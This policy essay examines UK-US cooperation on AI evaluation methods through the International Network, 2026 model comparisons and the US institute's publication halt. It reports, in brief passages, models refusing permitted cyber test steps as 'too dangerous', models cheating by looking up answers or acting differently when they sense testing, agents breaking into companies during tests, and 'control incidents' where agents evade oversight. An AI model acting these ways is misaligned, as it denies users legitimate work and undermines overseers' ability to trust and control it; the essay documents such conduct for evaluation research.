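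CAISI asked for comments by 31 March, including on which terms the field should standardize. Researchers at Princeton University replied that accuracy was not enough and urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of testing too. The Network was still citing the initial draft in July, and NIST does not seem to have published a final version by then.

The Network's members had meanwhile been working on principles of their own. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus in February, in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

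- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- match the test settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
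- make the results robust and state how uncertain they are
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of this advice, and most of it would be good even if the Network did not exist, so it is weak evidence that the members were adjusting their methods to match each other.

The members left the more contentious questions open. They did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm. They were also unsure what evaluators should prioritise, how much evaluators should disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model inside it.

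By July, three members had published papers on these questions, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's about priorities when resources are limited. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible while withholding details such as data on chemical weapons or ways to defeat a model's safeguards.

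Researchers from the UK and US institutes worked together on a more detailed method. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to study logs, the records of what a model reads, writes and does during a test. In the paper's main example, a model did worse than expected on a set of cybersecurity challenges. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that it had refused to perform key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". The low score was partly due to these refusals, so it was a poor measure of the model's abilities. Searching the logs for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, so the researchers needed a more sophisticated search.

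The Network describes this as a joint paper by the two institutes, which makes the partnership sound more equal than it was. Twelve of the 20 authors worked for the UK institute and one, Maia Hamin, worked for CAISI. The paper shows that staff were still developing methods together in April 2026, but not that the US institute had adopted those methods as its own policy.

### How to follow the July document

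The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is a guide for third-party evaluators on automated evaluations of language models, and it explicitly builds on the American draft.

Suppose a hospital asks an evaluator whether a language model knows enough about drug interactions to help its pharmacists. The evaluator first writes down why it is running the test and exactly what it wants to measure (the "measurement construct", in the Network's terms). "The ability to spot dangerous combinations of common prescription drugs" is precise enough to test, while "medical knowledge" is too vague. The precise wording also limits what the evaluator can claim afterwards.

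The evaluator then looks for an existing benchmark that measures this ability. It reads some of the questions, if available, and considers whether they are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models. It also has to consider contamination, because a model that saw the questions during training may do better on them than on new ones.

Next, the evaluator designs a protocol covering which questions to use, how to word the prompts and how to score the answers. The Network recommends scoring every model the same way. Prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to measure each model's best performance, since wording that suits one model may not suit another. This advice addresses the differences in scoring software and prompts that affected the Network's 2024 exercise.

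If an evaluator keeps rewording a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, the prompt may work only for those questions. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three non-overlapping sets. The last column of the table shows the Network's rule of thumb applied to a benchmark with 100 questions.

| Set | Recommended size | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Trying out the test by hand | 4 |
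| Tuning | 70–80% of questions | Adjusting prompts and settings | 72 |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of questions | Producing the final score | 24 |

The evaluator should not look at the final questions until it has finished tuning. The Network calls failing to keep them separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. Reserving questions for tuning makes the final result less precise, because each of the 24 remaining questions is worth about 4 percentage points. The Network notes that the number of questions used for exploring and tuning usually matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

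The evaluator starts with a small run to catch bugs before paying for a full one. It saves complete logs, the model version, the name of the company that hosted the model, the code and the settings. If it uses another language model to grade the answers, it checks a sample of the grades against human judgments.

Evaluators continue debugging throughout the test. Models sometimes cheat, for example by searching for the answers online. They may also behave differently if the prompt suggests that they are being tested. Hosting companies sometimes provide a degraded version of a model, so evaluators compare their early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

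The US institute, CAISI, was already making that last check in April 2026, when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's score on a science benchmark to rule out errors in its own setup. It also used Inspect, software created by the UK institute, to test the model as an agent. The shared software is stronger evidence of alignment than the eight principles, because switching would take CAISI time and could make its results harder to compare with British ones. But Inspect is free for anyone to use, so CAISI might have chosen it even without a British partner.

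### Different names for the same thing

CAISI's draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". Testers who know both terms can easily translate between them, but the terms suggest slightly different aims. "Optimisation" sounds like a search for the highest possible score. According to the Network's glossary, elicitation does not always aim for the upper limit of what a model can do, because an evaluator may want to measure how it performs in ordinary use.

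Only five months earlier, in its February list, the Network had used "elicitation" more narrowly, to mean testing a model's "best-case performance". The meaning of a technical term can therefore shift without any politician objecting.

The choice of term is also some evidence against the prediction that the stronger side's vocabulary spreads. The Network built on an American draft but preferred the term that the UK institute used in its published guidance. The UK had an advantage here because it was coordinating the Network and had promised to lead work on best practice documents.

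"Evaluation" is more likely to confuse people. The Network uses it to mean one set of tasks, and calls the whole exercise a "testing run". It warns that others often call a single set a "benchmark" and the whole exercise an "evaluation". CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, describes one evaluation with nine benchmarks, which the Network would call one testing run with nine evaluations. The Network does not always follow its own usage, and often calls public sets of questions benchmarks.

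Other terms were easier to share. The Network's definition of an agent is almost word for word the one Dubois and colleagues had published in April. Both describe a system that pursues goals autonomously, uses tools, and decides for itself how to do a task. The two definitions of a log match just as closely. A team mostly from the UK institute, with one author from CAISI, had therefore supplied definitions for a document issued in the name of all ten members.

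The Network defined "safeguards" in its glossary, but not "safety". The guide is about measuring capabilities, so it has little need for a definition of safety, and the word appears in it mostly in names and titles.

The Network was inconsistent even about the UK institute's name. Its bibliography credits two works from 2025 to the "UK AI Safety Institute" but one from 2024 to the "AI Security Institute". This would hardly stop anyone from finding or using the works.

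### What the document leaves out

The Network limited its advice to automated tests, mostly of models' capabilities, that use existing benchmarks. It excluded several other kinds of work:

- **Safeguard tests, agent evaluations and human uplift studies.**
- **Propensity evaluations,** which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.
- **Expert assessments** of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level.
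- **The interpretation of results,** as well as the design of new evaluations.

The omitted topics include most of the testing the UK and US institutes have publicly done together since 2025. Their work with OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safeguards, and their test of Kimi K3 measured how well the model could carry out cyber-attacks by itself. The Network says many of its practices also apply to agents, and directs evaluators to the American draft and other guides for more detail. Its members planned to pay particular attention to agents in their next documents.

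Leaving out interpretation avoided a likely source of political disagreement. Two institutes can agree that a model completed 32% of a set of hacking tasks and still disagree about whether its developer should release it. CAISI's draft has a separate part on analysing and reporting results, but the Network's document does not.

The two institutes have also developed their own statistical methods. In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI used generalised linear mixed models to estimate the uncertainty in test scores, and tried them on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Researchers from the UK institute had published another statistical framework in 2025. The Network cites the British framework but not the American report. It asks evaluators to report uncertainty and accepts several ways of doing so, so neither institute has to adopt the other's method.

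### How far behind were Chinese models?

Both institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, so their results show how well their methods matched. On 1 May, CAISI reported that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (the most capable models available). In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap for leading open-weight models at four to seven months.

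| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Chinese and American | Open-weight and closed |
| Subjects | Cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and maths | Cyber only |
| Tests | Nine benchmarks | 70 short tasks and several simulated network attacks |
| Scoring | One overall score, with equal weight for each subject | Separate results for each type of test |
| Estimated gap | About 8 months | 4 to 7 months |

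CAISI adapted its scoring from a method for comparing students' exam results. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model completes the task is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the test results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of completing a task.

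DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro completes half the time. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

For each type of test, AISI looked for an earlier closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases. It did not combine the results into one score. On the short tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. But in a simulated attack on a company network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for cyber tasks. This suggests a gap of more than seven months on that test, though AISI did not give a figure.

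AISI's headline range instead matches its results for another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on the short tasks and just under seven months behind in the simulated attack. The two institutes' findings about DeepSeek V4 Pro are therefore closer to each other than their headline figures are.

The figures still aren't directly comparable. Cyber tasks made up only a fifth of CAISI's overall score, and AISI warned readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities from its results.

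Their cyber tests also differed. CAISI's benchmark had 285 challenges from an online training platform, and it estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32% from only some of them. It set a limit of 1 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), using a weighted count. AISI gave models five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI said that differences in prompts, supporting software and token limits probably explained why its scores on a popular software benchmark tended to be lower than other evaluators' scores.

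The institutes also gave different impressions of whether the gap was growing. AISI found that the gap in cyber had narrowed from the six to ten months seen through most of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to estimate a more general gap of four to eight months, and said that this gap had narrowed over two years. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's results as showing a widening gap, but noted that an independent index showed a roughly constant one and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda.

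CAISI's written findings are more cautious than that article implies. CAISI wrote that American models tend to lead by about eight months, but did not say the lead is growing. It also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. This is a useful protection against bias, though it doesn't make the choice of subjects neutral. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had made its model look only about two months behind.

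Estimates for a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, also varied. NIST put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The research group Epoch AI put it six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. NIST's figure appears in a description of the model's cyber abilities, so it may not be comparable with CAISI's earlier estimate of eight months, which covered a different model and a wider range of subjects.

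In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI gave no figure in months. They compared models on the same tasks and combined methods that each had used separately. The simulated network attack came from AISI's own study, while the overall cyber score used the exam-style method from CAISI's earlier reports. This combination is the best evidence that their methods remained compatible.

Leading American models averaged 76.2% on the test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The Decoder argued that the results fit AISI's estimate of four to seven months. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a gap in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how quickly scores improve. AISI had warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large advances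 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### Testing for government narratives

One of the US institute's tests has no obvious British counterpart. In a December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI measured how far the model's answers aligned with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. On average, the model aligned with about 26% of them when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

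CAISI concluded that the model was "highly censored" in Chinese. "Censored" loosely describes this result, since a model can repeat a government's claims without refusing to discuss the alternatives. CAISI had also added questions since its previous report on DeepSeek's models, and warned that the two reports' scores were not directly comparable. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro included no results from this kind of test.

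The UK institute's 2025 research agenda doesn't include a similar test, and Peter Kyle had said that the institute would not look into freedom of speech. The closest British work is probably the multilingual exercise that the UK helped lead for the Network, which also compared models' answers in different languages but tested whether they followed safety rules, not whether they repeated political claims. The UK institute also researches manipulation, but that work is about how AI affects its users.

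This difference reflects the two governments' instructions, not the breakdown of a shared method. The UK would gain little from adopting a test its institute had no mandate to run. The Network did not have to resolve the difference, because its July document excludes propensity evaluations, which include tests of which claims a model tends to repeat.

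## What happened when the US institute stopped publishing its results in 2026?

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US institute to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The institute kept testing models and advising others on how to test them, and six weeks later it published one more set of results with the UK institute. The UK institute kept reporting on American models. The halt matters to the theory because a convention depends on each side seeing what the other does, so secrecy can weaken the convention even if both sides want to keep it.

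### Two directors leave

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the US institute. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration was feuding with.

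His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Department of Commerce official indicated everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held both jobs in November. The institute therefore had no long-term leader to defend its role while the White House was deciding who should test AI models.

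### The executive order of 2 June

In May, the US institute announced testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, then took the announcement down. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said the institute was told to remove it while the White House worked on an executive order. It is uncertain who gave that instruction. By 4 June, NIST's list of the institute's news had no entry for the agreements, and its newest item was the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

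Trump was expected to sign the executive order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting top AI executives, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The government would get access to new models for up to 30 days instead of 90, and the Secretary of Commerce would be among the officials consulted.

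In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified benchmarking process for measuring how well AI models could carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director would consult other officials and use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The agencies could share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

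The second was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. Because the 30 days came before this limited release, officials could see a model more than a month before the public did. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement.

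The order doesn't mention the US institute. The agencies had to consult the Secretary of Commerce through NIST's director, so the institute could contribute indirectly, but the order gave it no tasks of its own. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the institute's role was "being reduced or simply redefined". A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission.

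### The instruction to stop

The Wall Street Journal reported the halt on 9 June, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told the institute to temporarily stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. The 60 days ended on 1 August, but the Associated Press still said in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research.

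Testing continued. Two sources told Transformer that the institute was still evaluating the most advanced models. It also seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models in June. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. The institute still had some part in what followed, because Fall reportedly led talks with Anthropic about restoring access to the models, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*

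### The case for secrecy and the case against

Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluating models. The Journal quotes neither of them explaining why publication had to stop, and the White House praised Cairncross in its statement without addressing the halt.

The US institute could have given good security reasons for stopping. The NSA knows how sophisticated hackers operate, and can build that knowledge into a test only if the test stays secret. Developers would also find it hard to train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. A criminal can learn which model to use from scores alone, and a foreign government can learn which one to steal. The UK institute has accepted similar arguments, since it kept the details of its methods confidential from the start and withheld its biology results in 2024.

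The danger became more concrete that summer. OpenAI reported that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shortly afterward, in late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of the security case but opposed a complete halt. In a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he told Cairncross and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that the NSA's expertise was critical. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He also valued the institute's evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek, through which it had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models.

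Budd's compromise would fit the order, which calls for classified tests of cyber capabilities only. But the reported halt covered the institute's model assessments in general. The institute's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had included mathematics and abstract reasoning, and scores in those subjects seem unlikely to help a hacker.

Other critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry, though the article gives no example of this happening. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argued that officials should explain such consequential decisions "in the public eye".

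People also disagreed about how much testing the government should do. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it. OpenAI wanted the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that AI companies had good reasons to raise alarms about their models but also an economic incentive to "trumpet their capabilities". He concluded that the government needed to be able to evaluate the models itself. But if the government keeps the results secret, the public has to rely largely on the companies and on other outside testers.

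### The August tests and the White House's growing role

An unnamed White House official said the administration had finalised its voluntary cyber tests by 3 August, but did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released its testing framework.

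In August, Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing reports. In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead the force, which would answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

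On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House now had influence over the institute itself, which had recently taken its third name. Two unnamed former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute officially remained part of the Department of Commerce. Some people thought being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

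The US institute now has little money. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer reported in July that the UK institute received almost six times as much funding as the US institute and employed more than three times as many staff. The funding ratios may differ because the two outlets used different years or counted different spending.

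The US institute had published a detailed evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro only five weeks before the Journal's report, so its small budget doesn't explain the halt. The budget does give the institute a reason to value the partnership, since the much larger British team can run tests that the US institute may not be able to afford.

### Results stopped, but guidance continued

The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The table lists relevant publications from after the reported halt.

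| Date in 2026 | Publication | Type | Who issued it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Guide to automated evaluations | Methods | The Network, building on the US institute's January draft |
| 23 July | Assessment of Kimi K3 | Results | The UK and US institutes |
| 7 August | Draft framework for evaluating AI systems | Methods | NIST |
| 16 October | Practices for dealing with incidents during training and testing | Guidance | The US institute, the NSA and CISA |
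| 24 November | Draft guide to evaluating uplift | Methods | The US institute |

The July guide is weak evidence of what the US institute did after the halt, because it builds on a draft that was already public. NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method organisations can use to design their own assessments of AI systems. NIST asked readers to comment on the draft's definitions of test, evaluation, verification and validation ("TEVV"). This shows that NIST was still working openly on methods and vocabulary, but it is also weak evidence about the institute, because NIST's announcement doesn't name the institute.

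The October practices are better evidence, because the institute wrote them with two of the security agencies that Trump had put in charge of cyber testing. They also introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that get around its operator's rules or oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas it may be the target in a cybersecurity incident. If a hacker tricks an agent into causing harm, that isn't a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions. Other institutes could adopt this distinction even if they continued to say "AI".

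The institute was still working on methods in late November. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST requests comments by 22 February on the institute's draft about uplift, the extra help a person gets from using a model. The Network's July guide had left out studies of human uplift, so the American draft could give the Network's members a starting point, as the January draft had.

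NIST didn't abandon measuring models either. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July the agency announced AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

The assessment of Kimi K3 is the clearest exception to the halt. It gave detailed scores on cyber-attacks, the most sensitive subject, and appeared before the 60 days were over. The most likely explanation is that officials were less worried about publicising the abilities of a Chinese model. The institute's detailed public evaluations after the 2025 renaming had already concentrated on Chinese models, covering DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, with American models included for comparison. Because the institute was already publishing little about new American models, the halt deprived the public of less information about them than it might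 seem.

The UK institute published much more than the US institute about American models, including GPT-6 Astra. Transformer adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US institute found. The US institute may have given the companies findings that they did not publish, so the reports can't show which institute found more.

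The two governments had almost swapped positions. In February 2025, Peter Kyle said that the UK could not discuss its test results publicly but would share them with allies. By the summer of 2026, the UK institute was publishing results on leading American models, while the US kept its own results mostly secret.

### Why a convention needs visibility

In Lewis's account, people follow a convention because they expect others to follow it. If one institute can't see what the other is doing, it has less reason to expect this.

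Suppose a shared testing method is worth 4 to each institute if both use it and nothing if only one does. Keeping it costs each of them 3, mainly in staff time. If an institute thinks there is a probability *p* that its partner still uses the method, it should continue only if:

4*p* > 3

The UK therefore has to be more than 75% sure that the US is using the method. At 90%, it expects to gain 0.6 by continuing (3.6 − 3). After a year without American results, its confidence might fall to 60%. It would then expect to lose 0.6 by continuing, so it would stop, even if the US had used the method all along. The US would have no reason to continue either, although neither had wanted to leave and both would have gained 1 by carrying on.

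These numbers are invented, and the UK could keep a less costly method despite much more doubt. If the cost were 1, it would need to be only 25% sure. Secrecy therefore threatens costly joint methods, such as long simulations of cyber-attacks, more than less costly ones, such as a common definition.

Published guidance reduces the doubt less than results do, because results can show how testers actually ran a test and not just how they were supposed to run it. In the Network's 2024 maths test, the institutes unintentionally departed from the common method because their software extracted answers differently. They noticed only because they compared their scores and code.

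This kind of accidental drift is a bigger threat than a deliberate change, because neither institute can announce a difference it hasn't noticed. A government that wants a new standard, as Stein argued, has reason to announce it.

### Could the allies share results in secret?

The UK doesn't need the American results to be public, as long as it can see them. British and American intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets for decades, and the UK institute has close links to the intelligence community. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. If the two governments show each other their classified tests and results, the convention could be as secure as before.

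There is some evidence that the institutes share information privately. The Kimi K3 assessment combined a British simulation with an American scoring method, so they must have exchanged information after the halt. The 2024 memorandum also covers information sharing, and Transformer described it in July as still in place. But the Kimi K3 work covered a public model and produced a public report, so it doesn't show that the US shares classified results.

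The executive order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention allied governments. Access to a model also comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) advises companies to examine these protections and the permitted uses of their information before taking part. A company could therefore insist on terms that stop the NSA from sharing its results with the UK.

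Another reason for doubt is that the White House asked American companies, apparently only briefly, to withhold new models from the UK institute. Officials who wanted the US to review the models first might also have been reluctant to share what it found. No public document shows the US giving the UK institute its classified cyber benchmark or the results.

Sharing results in secret would also involve different people. The institutes spent two years learning how each other's tests worked, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were in charge of the new cyber tests. An exchange between the NSA and GCHQ could keep both governments well informed without helping the two institutes' staff match their methods. It would do even less for Network members such as Kenya, which may have no comparable intelligence relationship with the US and would have to rely on what the institutes publish.

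## Does self-enforcement explain what lasted, or does something else?

Self-enforcement probably explains part of what lasted, but other explanations fit much of the same evidence. After 2025 the British and American governments both wanted tests for cyber-attacks and dangerous weapons, so their interests hardly ever conflicted over the institutes' shared methods. American power had more effect on who could test new models than on what the shared guidance recommended. AI companies also kept giving the institutes models to test, and some technical staff and software stayed when directors changed.

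### Parallel politics

Two governments that want the same tests may run similar ones without a convention. On this account, the methods stayed compatible because Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick both turned their institutes towards national security within four months of each other, and the methods should diverge as soon as the governments' priorities do. If the cooperation is self-enforcing, the methods should be more resilient, because a government would accept some political difficulty to keep a useful method that its partner also uses.

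The two governments seemed to be moving together even before either renamed its institute. At a summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed a declaration on AI, but the UK and the US did not. The signatories included China and all eight of the Network's other members (AI Action Summit, 2025).

The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Most of their priorities concerned access to AI, jobs, competition, energy and international cooperation. On safety, they praised the earlier summits at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments that companies and governments had launched there. They did not ask anyone to adopt a testing method.

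The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration but objected, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with national security. The Law Gazette noted that the US declined to give its reasons. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying that he had not come to talk about AI safety (Shivaram, 2025, *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, NPR).

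If those reports are right, the two countries refused for opposite reasons, the UK because it wanted a more substantial agreement on governance and the US because it wanted a less ambitious one.

Some people suspected that the UK was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to find anything in the declaration that the government disagreed with. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it would help the UK keep working closely with American partners. Downing Street said the decision was about "our own national interest". Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* reports that the Prime Minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. The denial doesn't settle whether the UK was following Washington, because a government would probably deny following an ally either way.

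The UK institute's work that week is more informative. The UK government had not signed the declaration, but its institute was helping to lead the Network's multilingual exercise without the Americans, and all the other participants had signed. If shared politics had decided who worked with whom, the UK should have moved away from those partners and towards the Americans. The members had probably planned the exercise months earlier, though, and it would have been odd to cancel it over a declaration that barely mentioned their work.

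Shared political priorities are harder to rule out as an explanation for the tests that the UK and the US ran as a pair. Their joint work after 2025 covered safeguards and cyber-attacks, which both governments wanted to study. Both governments had dropped tests for bias, so neither institute had to choose between its partner and its own government on that subject.

We therefore can't tell whether the institutes would have kept a useful method after one government turned against it. The two sides' interests did conflict in September 2026, when the White House asked companies to withhold models from the UK institute. But that dispute was about access to the models, and neither side had proposed changing how to test them.

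### American power

An explanation based on power predicts that common methods will follow American preferences even when other countries would have chosen differently. It also predicts that the US will lose little by ignoring the others, because it is home to most of the leading developers.

The US institute, then called CAISI, described its aims in language that fits this account. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), released on 13 February, it said it took part in the Network to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised to keep advocating for US interests there. It said it had founded the Network and hosted the members' December meeting, but did not mention that the UK had become the Network's coordinator. It also said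 the members' consensus reflected many of its own projects, including its draft guide to benchmark tests.

CAISI's claim of influence is plausible, since the Network's July guide explicitly built on the American draft. But the order of events makes the February claim hard to check. The members met in December, CAISI published its draft on 30 January, and the Network published its areas of consensus two weeks later. The consensus may have come from CAISI's unpublished work, or CAISI may have included ideas from the December discussion in its draft. The draft and the consensus could also both have drawn on practices that most evaluators already accepted.

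CAISI was also writing for American readers. Lutnick had told it to represent American interests abroad and help the US dominate international standards, so it had good reason to describe the Network's work as an American success, regardless of how much CAISI had contributed.

The content of the guidance is better evidence of who influenced it, and the British contribution is easy to find there, for example in the term "capability elicitation" and the definition of an agent. Coordinating the work may have given the UK an influence over drafting that its AI industry could not have.

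Distinctively American values are also hard to find in the guidance. Most of the advice would suit an evaluator in any country, and the guide does not cover tests like those CAISI has run for Chinese government narratives. The US may never have asked to include them. Either way, American participation did not turn the Network's guidance into a version of Lutnick's mandate.

American power was much more visible in decisions about access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic decided in September 2026 to withhold the model from the UK institute, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release. According to the article, the decision worried British officials, who saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

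Washington had not cut the UK off completely, since the UK institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted its previous model, Mythos 5, to selected American organisations after a US government review, but had still let the UK institute test it. A general rule limiting such models to Americans would not explain why the institute could test Mythos 5 but not the latest model.

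The second prediction, that the US could leave without losing much, has some support. When the US institute missed the language exercise in February 2025, the others went ahead, and the US suffered no loss that outsiders could see. This fits poorly with self-enforcement in Stein's strict sense, which requires a departing party to lose something immediately. The US may have lost a chance to shape the exercise, but it could still use whatever the others published.

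Power and self-enforcement can both explain what lasted. In the payoff example with two competing protocols, a stronger country could decide which protocol both sides adopt, and neither would then gain by abandoning it. American influence counts against self-enforcement only if the UK kept using a common method because it feared a separate punishment, such as losing access to models. There is no public evidence that the US threatened such a punishment over methods.

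### The developers' interests

AI companies might prefer one set of government tests to two. If so, they should support both institutes, encourage them to use common methods, and bring them together to test new models. The institutes might then keep their methods aligned because the companies they depend on for models wanted them to, even if neither government cared.

The companies supported the US institute. In October 2024, before the presidential election, the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) organised a letter asking Congress to make the institute permanent. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and several universities and campaign groups. Congress did not do so, but the companies had taken a public position that did not depend on the institute's name or on Biden being president.

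OpenAI renewed the case in June 2026, on the same day that Trump signed an executive order giving new testing work to other agencies. Its proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), asked Congress to give the US institute a permanent legal basis, more money and access to secure government computers. Under the proposal, developers would have to submit their most capable models to the institute before public release once it had enough expertise. The institute could recommend changes but not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the institute missed its deadline.

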